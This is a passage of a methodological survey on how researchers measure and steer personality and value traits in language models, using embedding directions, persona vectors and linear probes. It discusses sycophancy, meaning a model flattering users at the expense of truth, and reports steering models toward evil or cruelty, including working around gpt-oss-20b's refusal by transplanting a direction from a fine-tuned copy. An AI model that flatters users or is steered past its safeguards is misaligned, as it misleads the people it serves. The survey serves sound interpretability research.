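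An earlier version of the method resembled the association test. Researchers embedded a question such as "Should I kill people?" together with a positive and a negative answer, and subtracted the question's similarity to the negative answer from its similarity to the positive one. Schramowski and colleagues replaced the answers with a direction. They chose 54 verbs, from "murder" to "compliment" with neutral ones such as "go" in between, put each into several question templates and averaged the resulting embeddings for each verb. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They used this as their "moral direction" and scored any other phrase by its projection onto that direction, rescaling the scores so that "kill people" got −1.

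To check the scores, they asked 29 students in Germany and 234 people from ten countries online to answer the same moral questions with yes or no. The share of yes answers, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, correlated with the model's scores at .78 for the students and .79 for the online group. Some of the results were:

| Phrase | BERT | Students | Online group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
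| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

The direction also picked the more acceptable of two similar statements, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person, in 84% of 966 pairs. These results are impressive for a direction built from 54 verbs, but they depended a lot on the choice of verbs. The direction accounted for only 25.6% of the variation among the chosen verbs. When the researchers used random verbs, the main direction accounted for 14.7% on average and correlated with the human answers moderately or not at all. The researchers therefore found a moral direction because they started with verbs that differ mostly in morality, not simply because morality is the main way in which BERT's embeddings of actions differ.

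The low score for eating meat could just as well be a measurement error as BERT's own opinion. The researchers validated the direction by its agreement with people, so when a score disagrees with people, the method provides no way to distinguish the two. The score may be low because most people who write about eating meat as a moral question object to it. Schramowski and colleagues say that they do not aim to show that such models understand morality, and they describe the scores as a reflection of the people who wrote the training text.

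They also used BERT's moral direction to filter the output of a different model, GPT-2. As GPT-2 wrote text, the program scored each likely continuation along this direction and removed those that scored too low. For prompts that tended towards toxicity, the probability of at least one toxic continuation fell from 71% to 31%. The filter worked because BERT's embeddings distinguish acceptable text from unacceptable text. GPT-2's own tendency to produce toxic text did not change, which shows that detecting a trait in text can be very different from having a disposition towards it.

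### SQuID and the structure of human values

More recent work uses embeddings to study how traits or values relate to each other. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) uses a questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. Its 57 items, three for each of 19 values, are statements such as "It is important to him/her to have a good time", and people rate how much the person described resembles them. In Schwartz's theory, the values form a circle. Neighbours such as achievement and power tend to go together, while opposites such as conformity and self-direction conflict, so people's ratings of them correlate negatively.

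Pellert and colleagues treat an embedding like a set of human ratings. A survey gives each item one number per respondent, and an embedding model gives each item one number per position in the vector, so researchers can correlate items using either set of numbers.

The obstacle is that raw embeddings almost never produce negative correlations. All the items are short English sentences about what matters to someone, and this common content makes even opposite items look alike. The researchers' method, called SQuID, applies the usual remedy for such a shared component and subtracts the average of all 57 embeddings from each one:

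adjusted embedding of item i = yᵢ − ȳ, where ȳ = (y₁ + … + y₅₇) / 57

In an invented example, three items, one each about independent thinking, new experiences and obeying rules, have the embeddings (12, 19, 29), (11, 20, 29) and (7, 21, 32). Subtracting their average, (10, 20, 30), gives the adjusted embeddings (2, −1, −1), (1, 0, −1) and (−3, 1, 2).

| Pair of items | Correlation before | Correlation after |
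|---|---|---|
| Independent thinking and new experiences | .99 | .87 |
| Independent thinking and obeying rules | .99 | −.98 |
| New experiences and obeying rules | 1.00 | −.94 |

The subtraction guarantees some opposition, because the adjusted vectors add up to zero and cannot all point the same way. With only two items, the adjusted vectors would be exact opposites whatever their content. Evidence that the method works therefore has to come from which values end up opposed, rather than from negative correlations alone.

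To test this, Pellert and colleagues combined the items into the 19 values, calculated the correlation for each of the 171 pairs of values, and compared these with correlations from surveys in 49 countries. With the best embedding model, the two sets correlated at .74, so the embeddings explained 55% of the variance in the survey correlations. When plotted on a plane with similar values close together, the values formed a circle much like Schwartz's. The items for each value also agreed with one another about as well as in human data, with an average Cronbach's alpha of .77, compared with .70 for people and −.05 for random vectors. The questionnaire is available online, so the embedding model may have seen it in training. The researchers doubt that this matters much, because they never told the model what they were trying to reconstruct.

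This is good evidence that the embeddings contain the structure of value concepts, including which values conflict, but it does not show which values the model itself holds. The correlations between people's survey answers have the same limitation. If every person reversed every answer, so that those who had called pleasure very important now called it unimportant, their values would be the opposite of what they were, but every correlation between items would stay exactly the same. Models with opposite values could likewise produce the same circle.

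Comparing whole matrices of similarities with human ratings is useful for other purposes, such as checking whether a model organises traits the way people do. But this again tests the model's concepts of traits rather than the traits it has.

### Factoring the probabilities of adjectives

A related method looks for trait structure in a model's output probabilities instead of its vectors. Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, gave models such as Llama 3.1 a personal story and asked for one adjective to describe the story's author. They recorded the log probability that the model assigned to each of 100 adjectives, such as "talkative", "kind" or "careless", instead of letting it answer. This produced a table with one row for each of 208 stories and one column for each adjective.

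Some adjectives are much more common than others. The average log-probability was −5.7 for "introverted" but −20.0 for "unenvious". The researchers therefore subtracted each adjective's average, which leaves only how much better or worse it fits one story than the others. They then split the adjusted table X̃ into three parts with singular value decomposition:

X̃ = UΣVᵀ

Each column of V is a factor, a pattern of adjectives that rise and fall together across stories. U contains each story's position on each factor, and Σ shows how much each factor matters. The first five factors explained 74.3% of the variance. Each corresponded roughly to one of the Big Five, but the adjective with the highest weight on the extraversion factor was "careless", which belongs to low conscientiousness.

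The experiment's materials made this result likely, though the paper presents it as a rediscovery of the Big Five. GPT-4 wrote the stories under instructions to play characters high or low on each of the Big Five, so the stories were designed to differ along exactly these dimensions. The 100 adjectives came from a psychologist's list of markers for the same dimensions. The experiment shows that Llama can recover the dimensions from stories that don't name them, but not that it would arrive at these five if the stories varied in other ways.

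The method is good at detecting traits expressed in text. With Llama 3.1 70B, a story's position on the five factors correctly identified, 79% of the time on average, whether its author was high or low on a trait. A regression trained on the adjective probabilities reached 91%, compared with 70% when researchers asked GPT-4 for a score. But the stories were written by GPT-4 playing a character and judged by Llama, so the results don't measure either model's own disposition.

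### When two kinds of goodness lie close together

The label on a direction can also be wrong. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models separate moral goodness from good grammar. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to planning an attack on a crowd, and made four versions of each, with anywhere from no grammatical errors to four or more. People rated morality and grammar almost independently, with a correlation of only .05.

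The researchers then used OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-large to build two directions, subtracting the embeddings of negative descriptions from those of positive ones. For morality they contrasted phrases such as "ethical" and "unethical", and for grammar phrases such as "well written" and "poorly written". The two directions correlated at .58. Each correlated at only .04 with a control direction for physical movement, so directions in this space do not all overlap this much.

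The consequences were worst for grammar. The sentences' scores on the grammar direction correlated at just .14 with human ratings of grammar but at .68 with human ratings of morality, so a researcher who relied on the label would have mostly measured morality instead. Scores on the moral direction correlated at .82 with human ratings of morality and −.01 with those of grammar, so checking that direction alone would not have revealed the problem with the pair.

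Cho and colleagues found the same problem inside several open-weight chat models, where it affected their answers. Qwen 2.5 7B rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, although its grammar is correct. When the researchers reversed the moral component of the hidden states while the model was rating grammar, its ratings moved closer to human ratings. This intervention is better evidence than any distance between embeddings, because it shows that the moral information interfered with the grammar ratings. But when the researchers told the models to reason step by step before giving a rating, the correlation between morality and grammar was no longer significant in any of the 11 models that had shown it.

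### From closeness to attitude

Before researchers can conclude from the closeness of two texts that a model holds an attitude, they have to exclude other explanations for the closeness. The most common one is that the distance reflects the training text. Caliskan and colleagues measured how strongly the names of 50 occupations were associated with women, and found that the association correlated at .90 with official figures for the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. If "nurse" lies near "woman" because most nurses are women and people write accordingly, then the distance reflects a fact about society rather than an opinion about who should be a nurse.

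An association that comes from the training text can still be the model's own, just as prejudices that people pick up from reading are still theirs. A stronger form of the corpus objection is that an association left by the training text is compatible with almost any behaviour. GloVe is only a table of numbers, so it can contribute to unfair treatment only if somebody builds a program around it. Caliskan and colleagues describe a simple program that scores film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is. It would give a review a higher score if the actors had European-American names than if they had African-American ones. The harm would come from how the program uses the association, and a different program could use the same vectors to detect prejudice in job advertisements.

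Researchers can test how much the training text explains. In *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) hypothesized that models' traits would mirror their training data, and scored both the datasets and the text the models generated with the same personality classifier. They focused on models that had not been further trained as assistants, since developers can train an assistant to display whatever personality they want. That restriction matters because most people use assistants. Cho and colleagues compared models before and after such training, and found that the moral and grammatical projections overlapped in both versions. In the middle layers of Qwen 2.5 7B, the overlap was about the same in both, as expected if it comes from the training corpus. But at one layer of Mistral-Small 24B, the correlation between the two kinds of projection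 differed by 1.07 between the versions, which is possible only if it changed sign, so the training corpus cannot be the whole explanation there.

Shared wording is harder to exclude, because texts about the same thing tend to use the same words. SQuID removes only what all 57 items have in common, so wording shared by just three of them remains. The three items about protecting nature had an alpha of .92 in the best embedding model and .83 in people, and it is hard to write three such items without repeating "nature" or a similar word. Wording may also have contributed a little to the overlap between morality and grammar, since some of the negative descriptions of each contain a negation ("unethical" and "without honor" for morality, "ungrammatical" and "linguistically incorrect" for grammar). To test for the influence of wording, Plisiecki suggests comparing the similarity of texts that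 say the same thing in different words with the similarity of texts that look alike but mean different things. In a good measuring instrument, the first should be clearly higher. For example, "She never hurts anyone" should lie closer to "She is gentle with everybody" than to "She always hurts someone".

Even a flawless embedding may come from a different model than the one being studied. Cho and colleagues used embedding models as the closest available approximation to closed chat models, but their results show how rough the approximation can be. In OpenAI's embedding model, morality was entangled with grammar but not with price (a correlation of −.06). GPT-5.4 nano, a chat model from the same company, showed the opposite pattern. Its grammar ratings were barely correlated with the morality of a sentence (.09), but its ratings of an object's value were more strongly correlated with it (.46),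 so it tended to rate a watch as less valuable when the sentence described a crime. Cho and colleagues suggest that closed chat models may still confuse morality with grammar internally and correct the confusion in later processing. They may be right, but outsiders cannot check, and anyone relying on the embedding model would have wrongly predicted both kinds of rating.

*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested the inference on people, who can report their attitudes. Participants talked with an AI that tried to change their minds, and the researchers measured how far the embeddings of their messages moved towards the AI's position between the first and third rounds. Two different embedding measures agreed fairly well about individual messages (r = .73). But this movement did not significantly correlate with how much people said their attitudes had changed, whereas scores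 from a GPT model that read the messages correlated modestly. People's reports of their own attitudes are imperfect too, so this failure is not decisive, but it shows that two embedding measures can agree with each other and still miss the writer's attitude. Distances between embedded texts are even weaker evidence about what the embedding model, or a related chat model, is disposed to do, because the embedding model did not write the texts. Directions built from a chat model's own contrasting responses at least come from the model being measured.

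## Extracting a trait direction from contrasting texts

Researchers can have a chat model write the reference texts. They tell it to be cruel and ask it everyday questions, then tell it to be kind and ask the same questions. They subtract the model's average hidden state on the kind answers from its average on the cruel ones. The result, called the difference in means, is a trait direction.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) treats concepts as directions in a model's internal representations. Researchers can find these directions by comparing the model's representations of contrasting texts, then use them to alter its output. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi et al., 2025) automates this approach for character traits and uses the directions to monitor and steer models. Many later studies adapt its method.

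### The recipe

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, applied the recipe to both poles of each Big Five trait. It has seven steps:

1. Researchers describe the trait. For low openness, the description mentions a preference for routine, tradition and practicality.
2. A language model expands the description into five pairs of opposed instructions, forty questions and a scoring guide. One pair asks for traditional methods and for novel ones. The questions mention neither, and one simply asks how to organise the workflow of a team project. Half of the questions are for extraction and half for checking the result.
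3. The model under study answers the twenty extraction questions under every instruction, which gives 100 answers for each side.
4. A judge model, often GPT-4.1-mini, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and researchers discard the failures. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps a pair only if the positive answer scores at least 50 and the negative one less than 50.
5. For each remaining answer, researchers average the hidden states over its tokens, separately at every layer.
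6. They average the results over all answers on each side and subtract.
7. They choose a layer, usually by adding the direction at several layers and seeing where the trait increases most in new answers.

If h(x) is the average hidden state of answer x at one layer, and D⁺ and D⁻ are the two sets of answers, the direction at that layer is

v = mean of h(x) over all x in D⁺ − mean of h(x) over all x in D⁻

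In an invented example, a hidden state has three numbers, which vary with a text's topic, cruelty and curtness. The model's cruel answer about a lost wallet has three tokens, with hidden states (5, 3, 4), (6, 4, 3) and (7, 5, 5), so their average, h(x), is (6, 4, 4).

| Question | Cruel answer | Kind answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do with a lost wallet | (6, 4, 4) | (6, 1, 2) | (0, 3, 2) |
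| How to get ahead at work | (2, 6, 4) | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 5, 4) |
| Average | (4, 5, 4) | (4, 1, 1) | (0, 4, 3) |

The topic cancels because both answers to a question are about the same thing, but curtness remains because this model's cruel answers happen to be curt. The direction (0, 4, 3), which has length 5, therefore mixes cruelty and curtness. Projecting onto it gives a harmless one-line reply at (3, 1, 6) a cruelty score of (4×1 + 3×6) / 5 = 4.4, which is higher than the score of (4×5 + 3×0) / 5 = 4.0 for a cruel but long-winded letter at (3, 5, 0).

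The subtraction leaves everything that differs systematically between the two sets of answers, and the persona is only part of that. *SYNC* (2026) describes the result more narrowly, saying that the subtraction cancels what the two answers share and leaves the persona.

### When the model won't play the part

This method works only if the model will act out the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried 53 traits on two open-weight models. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any examples when the instruction contained the word "evil", which left D⁺ empty. The researchers took a direction from a fine-tuned version of the model and added it to the original, which brought out the trait, although some refusals remained in the model's written reasoning. The empty D⁺ therefore did not mean that the model lacked a direction for evil.

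Half-hearted role-play is harder to notice than an empty set. If a model adds a warning to each cruel answer, the direction will partly separate answers with warnings from answers without them. The judge catches outright refusals, but an answer that scores 55 may still contain a lot of hedging.

Feng and colleagues had trouble inducing self-interest, the low pole of agreeableness. Steering Qwen2.5-7B at their strongest setting raised its self-interest score only from 7.7 to 20.8, while its carelessness score rose from 2.8 to 96.2. They attribute the difference to safety training, but a poor direction, built from examples that expressed self-interest only weakly, could also explain it. The difficulty is also not general, since the same method brought Llama 3 8B's antagonism score to 4.75 out of 5 on another benchmark.

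The choice of judge seems to matter little. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, repeated their extraction with a judge from a different company, and the two directions for each trait had a cosine similarity of at least .93. Three human experts rated 200 answers for Feng and colleagues, and their ratings had an average correlation of .91 with those of GPT-4.1-mini. The choice of model that writes the instructions matters somewhat more. When Feng and colleagues used a very small Qwen model instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write them, the steered model's average score on a personality benchmark fell from 9.60 to 8.93 out of 10.

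### Removing wording and other cues

Poorly matched pairs make the contamination worse. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a request for a professional email about quarterly results with a request to text a friend about them. The resulting direction could reflect formality, but also whether the message is an email or a text message, or how long it is.

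Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, measured how much such cues contribute. They steered four models with directions for risk-taking while the models played a card-flipping game and a balloon-inflating game. Some of these directions came from instructions such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible". Such a direction might make a model play riskily only by making it favour large numbers.

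To test this, the researchers built twelve more directions for cues such as large quantities, the wording of the task and the format of the answer. They removed the components along these directions from the risk direction. In the invented example, removing the curtness direction (0, 0, 1) from (0, 4, 3) leaves (0, 4, 0), which correctly ranks the cruel letter above the harmless reply. In the real experiment, the cleaned directions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% confidence interval 18 to 47%), and most of the loss came from removing the quantity cues.

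This technique removes only the cues that somebody has thought of, and it can also remove part of the trait itself. In the card game, taking risks means turning over many cards, so a preference for large numbers may be part of the trait there, as Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge.

### Choosing tokens and a layer

The recipe averages over the tokens of the answer, but a direction can also be computed from the prompt. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes each direction in three ways, from the average over the prompt, the average over the answer and the last token of the prompt, and uses the answer average in its experiments. An average over the prompt includes the instruction, so the direction would partly separate the word "cruel" from the word "kind". Using only the last token of the prompt avoids most of this problem. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses that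 token because it reflects the model's state before the answer begins. But that state may represent having been told to be cruel more than cruelty itself.

An average over the answer depends on what the model wrote, including the answer's length and vocabulary. It can also still reflect the instruction, because each token's hidden state draws on all the tokens before it. Researchers could check for this by running the finished answers through the model again without the instruction. Even then, it would be unclear whether the direction encodes a pattern of behaviour or only the form of the output that expresses it. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) raises this more basic doubt about existing personality directions.

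The choice of layer can greatly affect steering. When Feng and colleagues added their directions to Qwen2.5-7B at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, the average trait scores were 50.5, 53.0, 56.9, 71.4 and 56.7, so they chose layer 20. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that persona directions in this model change sharply at layer 20 and then stay stable through the last layer. (In Llama 3.1 8B, the change happens at layer 14.) Layer 25 should therefore contain much the same direction as layer 20, even though steering works far less well at layer 25. The best layer for steering may not be the best one for measurement, and few researchers choose a layer by how well it measures a trait.

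Choosing a layer after seeing the results also makes the results look better than they are. With 28 layers to try, one will probably do well by luck. Feng and colleagues compared layers on the same held-out questions they used to show that steering works. Their best layer led by 14.5 points, which is unlikely to be luck, but for a subtler trait the lead could easily be noise. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the layer on one set of questions and reporting results on another, or by fixing a single layer in advance for all traits.

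### Instructions, characters and stories

Directions also depend on who has the trait in the contrasting texts. When researchers instruct the model itself to be cruel, its answers are both cruel and an act, so a direction extracted by contrasting them with its ordinary answers includes both differences. Geng and colleagues, who extracted directions for 385 traits, instead contrast opposite poles of each trait, so that the model is acting in both sets of texts. This may help less for traits like cruelty, because a model told to be kind barely has to depart from its usual character.

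Instructions also leave it unclear whether the direction represents the model's own cruelty or cruelty in the conversation generally. To separate the two, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* extracts one direction for a trait in the model and another for the same trait in the user, then subtracts the second from the first. The result should be specific to the model's side of the conversation.

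Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, with 1,200 answers for each role. A judge then sorted the answers by whether the model fully played the role, played it while still calling itself an AI, or did not play it. Role-play introduces whole characters, so a model's average hidden state while playing a pirate will reflect ships and slang as well as recklessness. A trait direction built from characters therefore needs many characters who share the trait but have little else in common.

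Even then, one difference between characters tends to dominate. In all three models that Lu and colleagues studied, the main dimension ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the default assistant was near the consultant end. If a study's cruel characters are mostly fantasy villains and its kind ones mostly nurses and tutors, the "cruelty" direction will largely measure distance from the default assistant.

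The contrasting texts can also be about a third party instead of the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues needed such texts because they studied base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants and do not reliably follow instructions. They had the model write evil and harmless texts about a character, usually called Alex, by continuing a description of how Alex would act in some situation, a dialogue that included Alex, or a short story. The judge accepted 72% of the pairs generated from descriptions, 28% from stories and 14% from dialogues.

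The three resulting directions for evil had cosine similarities below .5 with one another, far more than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions but far less than the 1 of identical directions. Yet all three steered about equally well, raising the average evil score by 10 to 13 points out of 100. On dialogues, the direction from stories had a larger effect than the direction from dialogues (25.5 points against 18.8). Good steering is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found *the* direction for a trait. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) makes the same point about directions for how good or bad a situation is, which can reliably change behaviour while combining several correlated features.

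The genre also affected which kind of evil appeared. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the steered texts by a psychologist's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, revenge for wounded pride, harm in the service of an ideal, and sadism. In OLMo-3-7B, the direction from descriptions produced more revenge for wounded pride, while the direction from dialogues produced more idealism and very little sadism. In a second model, Apertus-8B, the direction from dialogues made sadism more common, so the effect of genre differs between models.

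Kocielnik and colleagues also extracted directions without using trait words. They divided the situations in a game by how much risk the model took, and subtracted one group's average hidden state from the other's. These directions changed the model's risk-taking in all 16 tests, but kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers applied them to the other game. They capture the task as well as the trait. By contrast, directions built from descriptions of adventurous people, which mention no task, did not reliably change behaviour in either game.

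### Overlapping traits

Feng and colleagues describe their ten directions as approximately orthogonal (at right angles to one another), but some pairs are far from orthogonal. The cosine similarity is .75 between calm and dependable and .64 between outgoing and careless. This is a serious problem for measurement, because a text that lies 4 units along the dependable direction, with no other component, would still have a projection of 3 on the calm direction.

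The researchers explain the overlaps as stereotypes in the training text, where calm people are often dependable. Calm and dependable may instead overlap because both describe the default assistant. When Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the main dimension ran from traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm to traits such as flippant and bitter. Feng and colleagues report scores consistent with this explanation for their unsteered model, 96.1 for calm and 93.5 for dependable.

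The amount of overlap varies between models. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports average cosine similarities between trait directions of .22 and .15 in two Qwen 3.5 models, but only .09 in Llama 3.1 8B and .08 in Gemma 3 27B. These averages can be low even when some pairs of directions overlap strongly, because positive and negative values cancel.

A shared component can also hide the opposition between traits. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tunes 24 copies of one model to have different traits, then finds each trait's direction by subtracting the original model's average hidden state from the copy's. All 276 pairs of directions had positive cosine similarities, even when the traits were opposites in behaviour. About half of each direction's length came from a component that all the copies shared, which seems to reflect fine-tuning in general.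 With this component removed, the directions for expected opposites were still no more opposed than random pairs (p = .68).

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) made all the Big Five directions orthogonal to one another, which made steering much weaker. The paper then separated only pairs with a cosine similarity above .5. But *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the more two traits' directions align, the harder it is to suppress one trait while preserving the other.

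### Sycophancy as a mixture of traits

Some researchers hope to use overlaps to explain one trait in terms of others. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth, is a combination of more basic traits. They use the six traits of the HEXACO model, which adds honesty-humility to relatives of the Big Five. In their terms, the sycophancy direction s would be a weighted sum of trait directions:

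s ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₆v₆

They suggest several possible mixtures of narrower traits. In one, a flexible and sentimental character with little curiosity agrees with people to keep the peace. In another, a confident and patient but immodest character flatters people to gain status.

The published results are preliminary. Jain and colleagues wrote 200 contrasting pairs for sycophancy and for each of the six HEXACO traits, extracted directions from four small models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters), and compared them by cosine similarity. Sycophancy was most similar to extraversion and had little or no similarity to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. It was also noticeably similar to honesty-humility, which is odd because the HEXACO inventory describes people low in that trait as flatterers. The researchers suggest that modesty, a component of honesty-humility, may encourage sycophancy.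 Alternatively, the two sets of pairs may share some wording, and the researchers say their texts need more varied language.

The cosine similarities also can't serve as the weights. Suppose sycophancy were the same direction as agreeableness, and agreeableness had a similarity of .6 with extraversion. Sycophancy would then also have a similarity of .6 with extraversion, even though extraversion's weight in the mixture would be zero. Researchers would have to estimate all six weights together and then steer with the mixture to see whether the model becomes more sycophantic. Jain and colleagues planned such steering experiments but had not yet run them.

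### An axis without a score

Even a perfectly clean direction would not show how cruel the model usually is. The model wrote both the cruel and the kind answers on request, so a usually kind model and a usually cruel one could write the same answers and yield the same direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted a working direction for evil from OLMo-3 after 0.22% of its initial training, long before it had a default assistant whose disposition anyone could measure.

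Zeng and colleagues classify traits by how a model behaves by default. They call a trait "natural" if the model's ordinary answers score at least 70 out of 100 and steering adds no more than 10 points. All nine traits they tested for agents, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. But the evidence that a model is resourceful by default comes from the judge's ratings of its ordinary answers, which don't require a trait direction.

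Researchers can project a model's ordinary answers onto the direction, but how they interpret the resulting number depends on the examples at either end. In the invented example, the cruel answers have an average projection of 6.4 and the kind ones 1.4, so an ordinary answer with a projection of 2.4 would lie a fifth of the way from kind to cruel. If the instructions had asked for more extreme cruelty, the cruel answers would lie further out and the same ordinary answer would lie proportionally closer to the kind end. To build a scale that doesn't shift with the instructions, researchers need texts whose level of the trait is known independently, for example from human ratings.

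## Training probes to predict trait scores

Researchers who have an independent trait score for every text can look for the direction that best predicts those scores, instead of subtracting one group of texts from another. To find it, they train a probe, a simple model that takes a hidden state as input and outputs a predicted score. The scores it learns from are called labels. A probe measures whatever its labels measure, and researchers have taken labels from sources such as fictional characters, voting records and a model's own choices.

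### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state x by a weight and adds up the results:

ŷ = w · x + b

Here ŷ is the predicted score and b is a constant. The weights w form a vector, which serves as the trait direction. A common way to find them is ridge regression, which chooses the w and b that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first part adds up the squared errors over all training texts. The second part penalises large weights, and researchers choose its strength, λ.

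The penalty matters because a hidden state contains thousands of numbers and researchers often have only a few hundred labelled texts, so there are many weight vectors that fit the labels perfectly. Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, the first for cruelty and the second for curtness. One training letter is cruel and curt, at (1, 1), and people rate its cruelty at 2. The other is kind and long-winded, at (−1, −1), and they rate it −2. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all predict both ratings exactly. With a very small λ, ridge regression gives weights close to (1, 1), because (1, 1) has a squared length of 2 and the others have 4. The probe then gives a kind but curt letter at (−1, 1) a score of 0 instead of −2. If the researchers add this letter and a cruel but long-winded one at (1, −1) to the training set, only (2, 0) fits exactly. A probe can separate cruelty from curtness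 only if the training texts include letters that have one without the other.

A probe has so many weights that it could fit random scores as well as real ones, so a good fit to the training texts is almost no evidence that it can predict scores for new texts. Researchers therefore test the probe on texts they held out of training. In cross-validation, they divide the texts into groups and predict the scores in each group with a probe trained on the other groups. They then report the correlation between predicted and true scores, or the accuracy if the labels are categories.

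If a probe predicts well on held-out data, then a weighted sum of the hidden states can recover the label. This doesn't show that the model uses that information when it writes. A probe trained on human ratings can also make a model's representation of traits look more humanlike than it is, because training picks out whatever in the hidden states agrees with the ratings.

### Control tasks

Held-out accuracy can still mislead if the test cases repeat something from the training cases. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict whether a word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random part of speech, so "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can succeed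 at this only by memorising the label of each word. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that if selectivity is low, researchers cannot tell whether the probe relied on the property they care about or on something irrelevant. The choice of layer raises the same problem. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because a word's identity is easier to recover from the first layer.

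*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind selectivity, that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. The hidden states contain the identity of each word, and the random labels depend only on that identity. The paper tested a different kind of probe, which reached 74% on a control task although other evidence suggested that it was highly selective.

In research on traits, the repeated item is more often a character or an author than a word. If a villain's answers appear in both the training set and the test set, a probe may identify the villain and give the right score without detecting cruelty. Researchers can prevent this by testing the probe only on characters that were not in the training set. They can also measure the effect by assigning each character a random score, training a probe on those scores, and checking how well it predicts them from new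 answers by the same characters.

For numerical labels, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) trains one probe on the true values and another on shuffled values, then reports how much lower the first probe's error is, as a fraction of the second's. If the errors are 0.2 and 0.8, for example, the reduction is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

Shuffling all the labels can make a control too easy to beat, because it also destroys any shortcut the real probe might have used. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help the model answer correctly without the reasoning. Early states help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in its main analysis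 beat this control. The equivalent for a cruelty probe would be to shuffle ratings only among equally curt letters.

### Labels from fictional characters

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Elizabeth Bennet and Tony Soprano. The model gave a rating and a short explanation for every item. They used the ratings to calculate each character's five trait scores, which served as labels, and used the explanations as the character's description. They then gave the model these descriptions together with ten questions from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for language models, and recorded its hidden states. Some questions, such as a request to describe a difficult decision, left much more room for personality than others, such as one about the primary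 colours.

For each trait and layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states of all characters with the same score and fitted a linear regression to the averages, without the ridge penalty. Ten items rated from 1 to 5 allow only 41 different totals, so each regression had at most 41 points and thousands of weights. A regression with so few points can fit its training data exactly, so only tests on new material can show whether it predicts the trait.

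Frising and Balcells tested the trait directions on new prompts built around adjectives associated with the high or low end of each trait. Projections onto the directions separated the high adjectives from the low ones cleanly for all five traits, and best in the middle to late layers. They present these results as ROC curves, one per layer for each trait, which show what share of the high-trait adjectives each cut-off catches and what share of the low-trait ones it wrongly includes. They don't give accuracy figures, so it is hard to say which trait the probes detect best.

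Llama generated both the trait scores and the hidden states that the probes used to predict them, so a probe could accurately predict Tony Soprano's neuroticism score even if that score didn't fit the character. The website where the researchers found their characters also has ratings by people, which would be more independent labels.

The descriptions also contain strong clues to the characters' traits and identities. Tony Soprano's includes "I have a bit of a temper", which is practically an answer to a questionnaire item, so a probe might respond to the wording. The descriptions contain no names, but GPT-5 identified Tony Soprano and Lady Mary Crawley from theirs on its first guess. The adjective test makes it unlikely that the probes merely recognise characters, but because it consists of trait words, the probes could pass it by detecting trait concepts. At most, the probes detect the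 trait expressed by a character described in the prompt, and they provide no evidence about the default assistant's disposition.

Frising and Balcells also steered the model with these directions. They showed it five extraverted and five introverted statements, half of them from the questionnaire used to produce the labels, and asked it to choose the five that fitted it best. Steering along the extraversion direction moved its choices from one extreme to the other, at least when the direction came from hidden states averaged over the prompt. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no effect.

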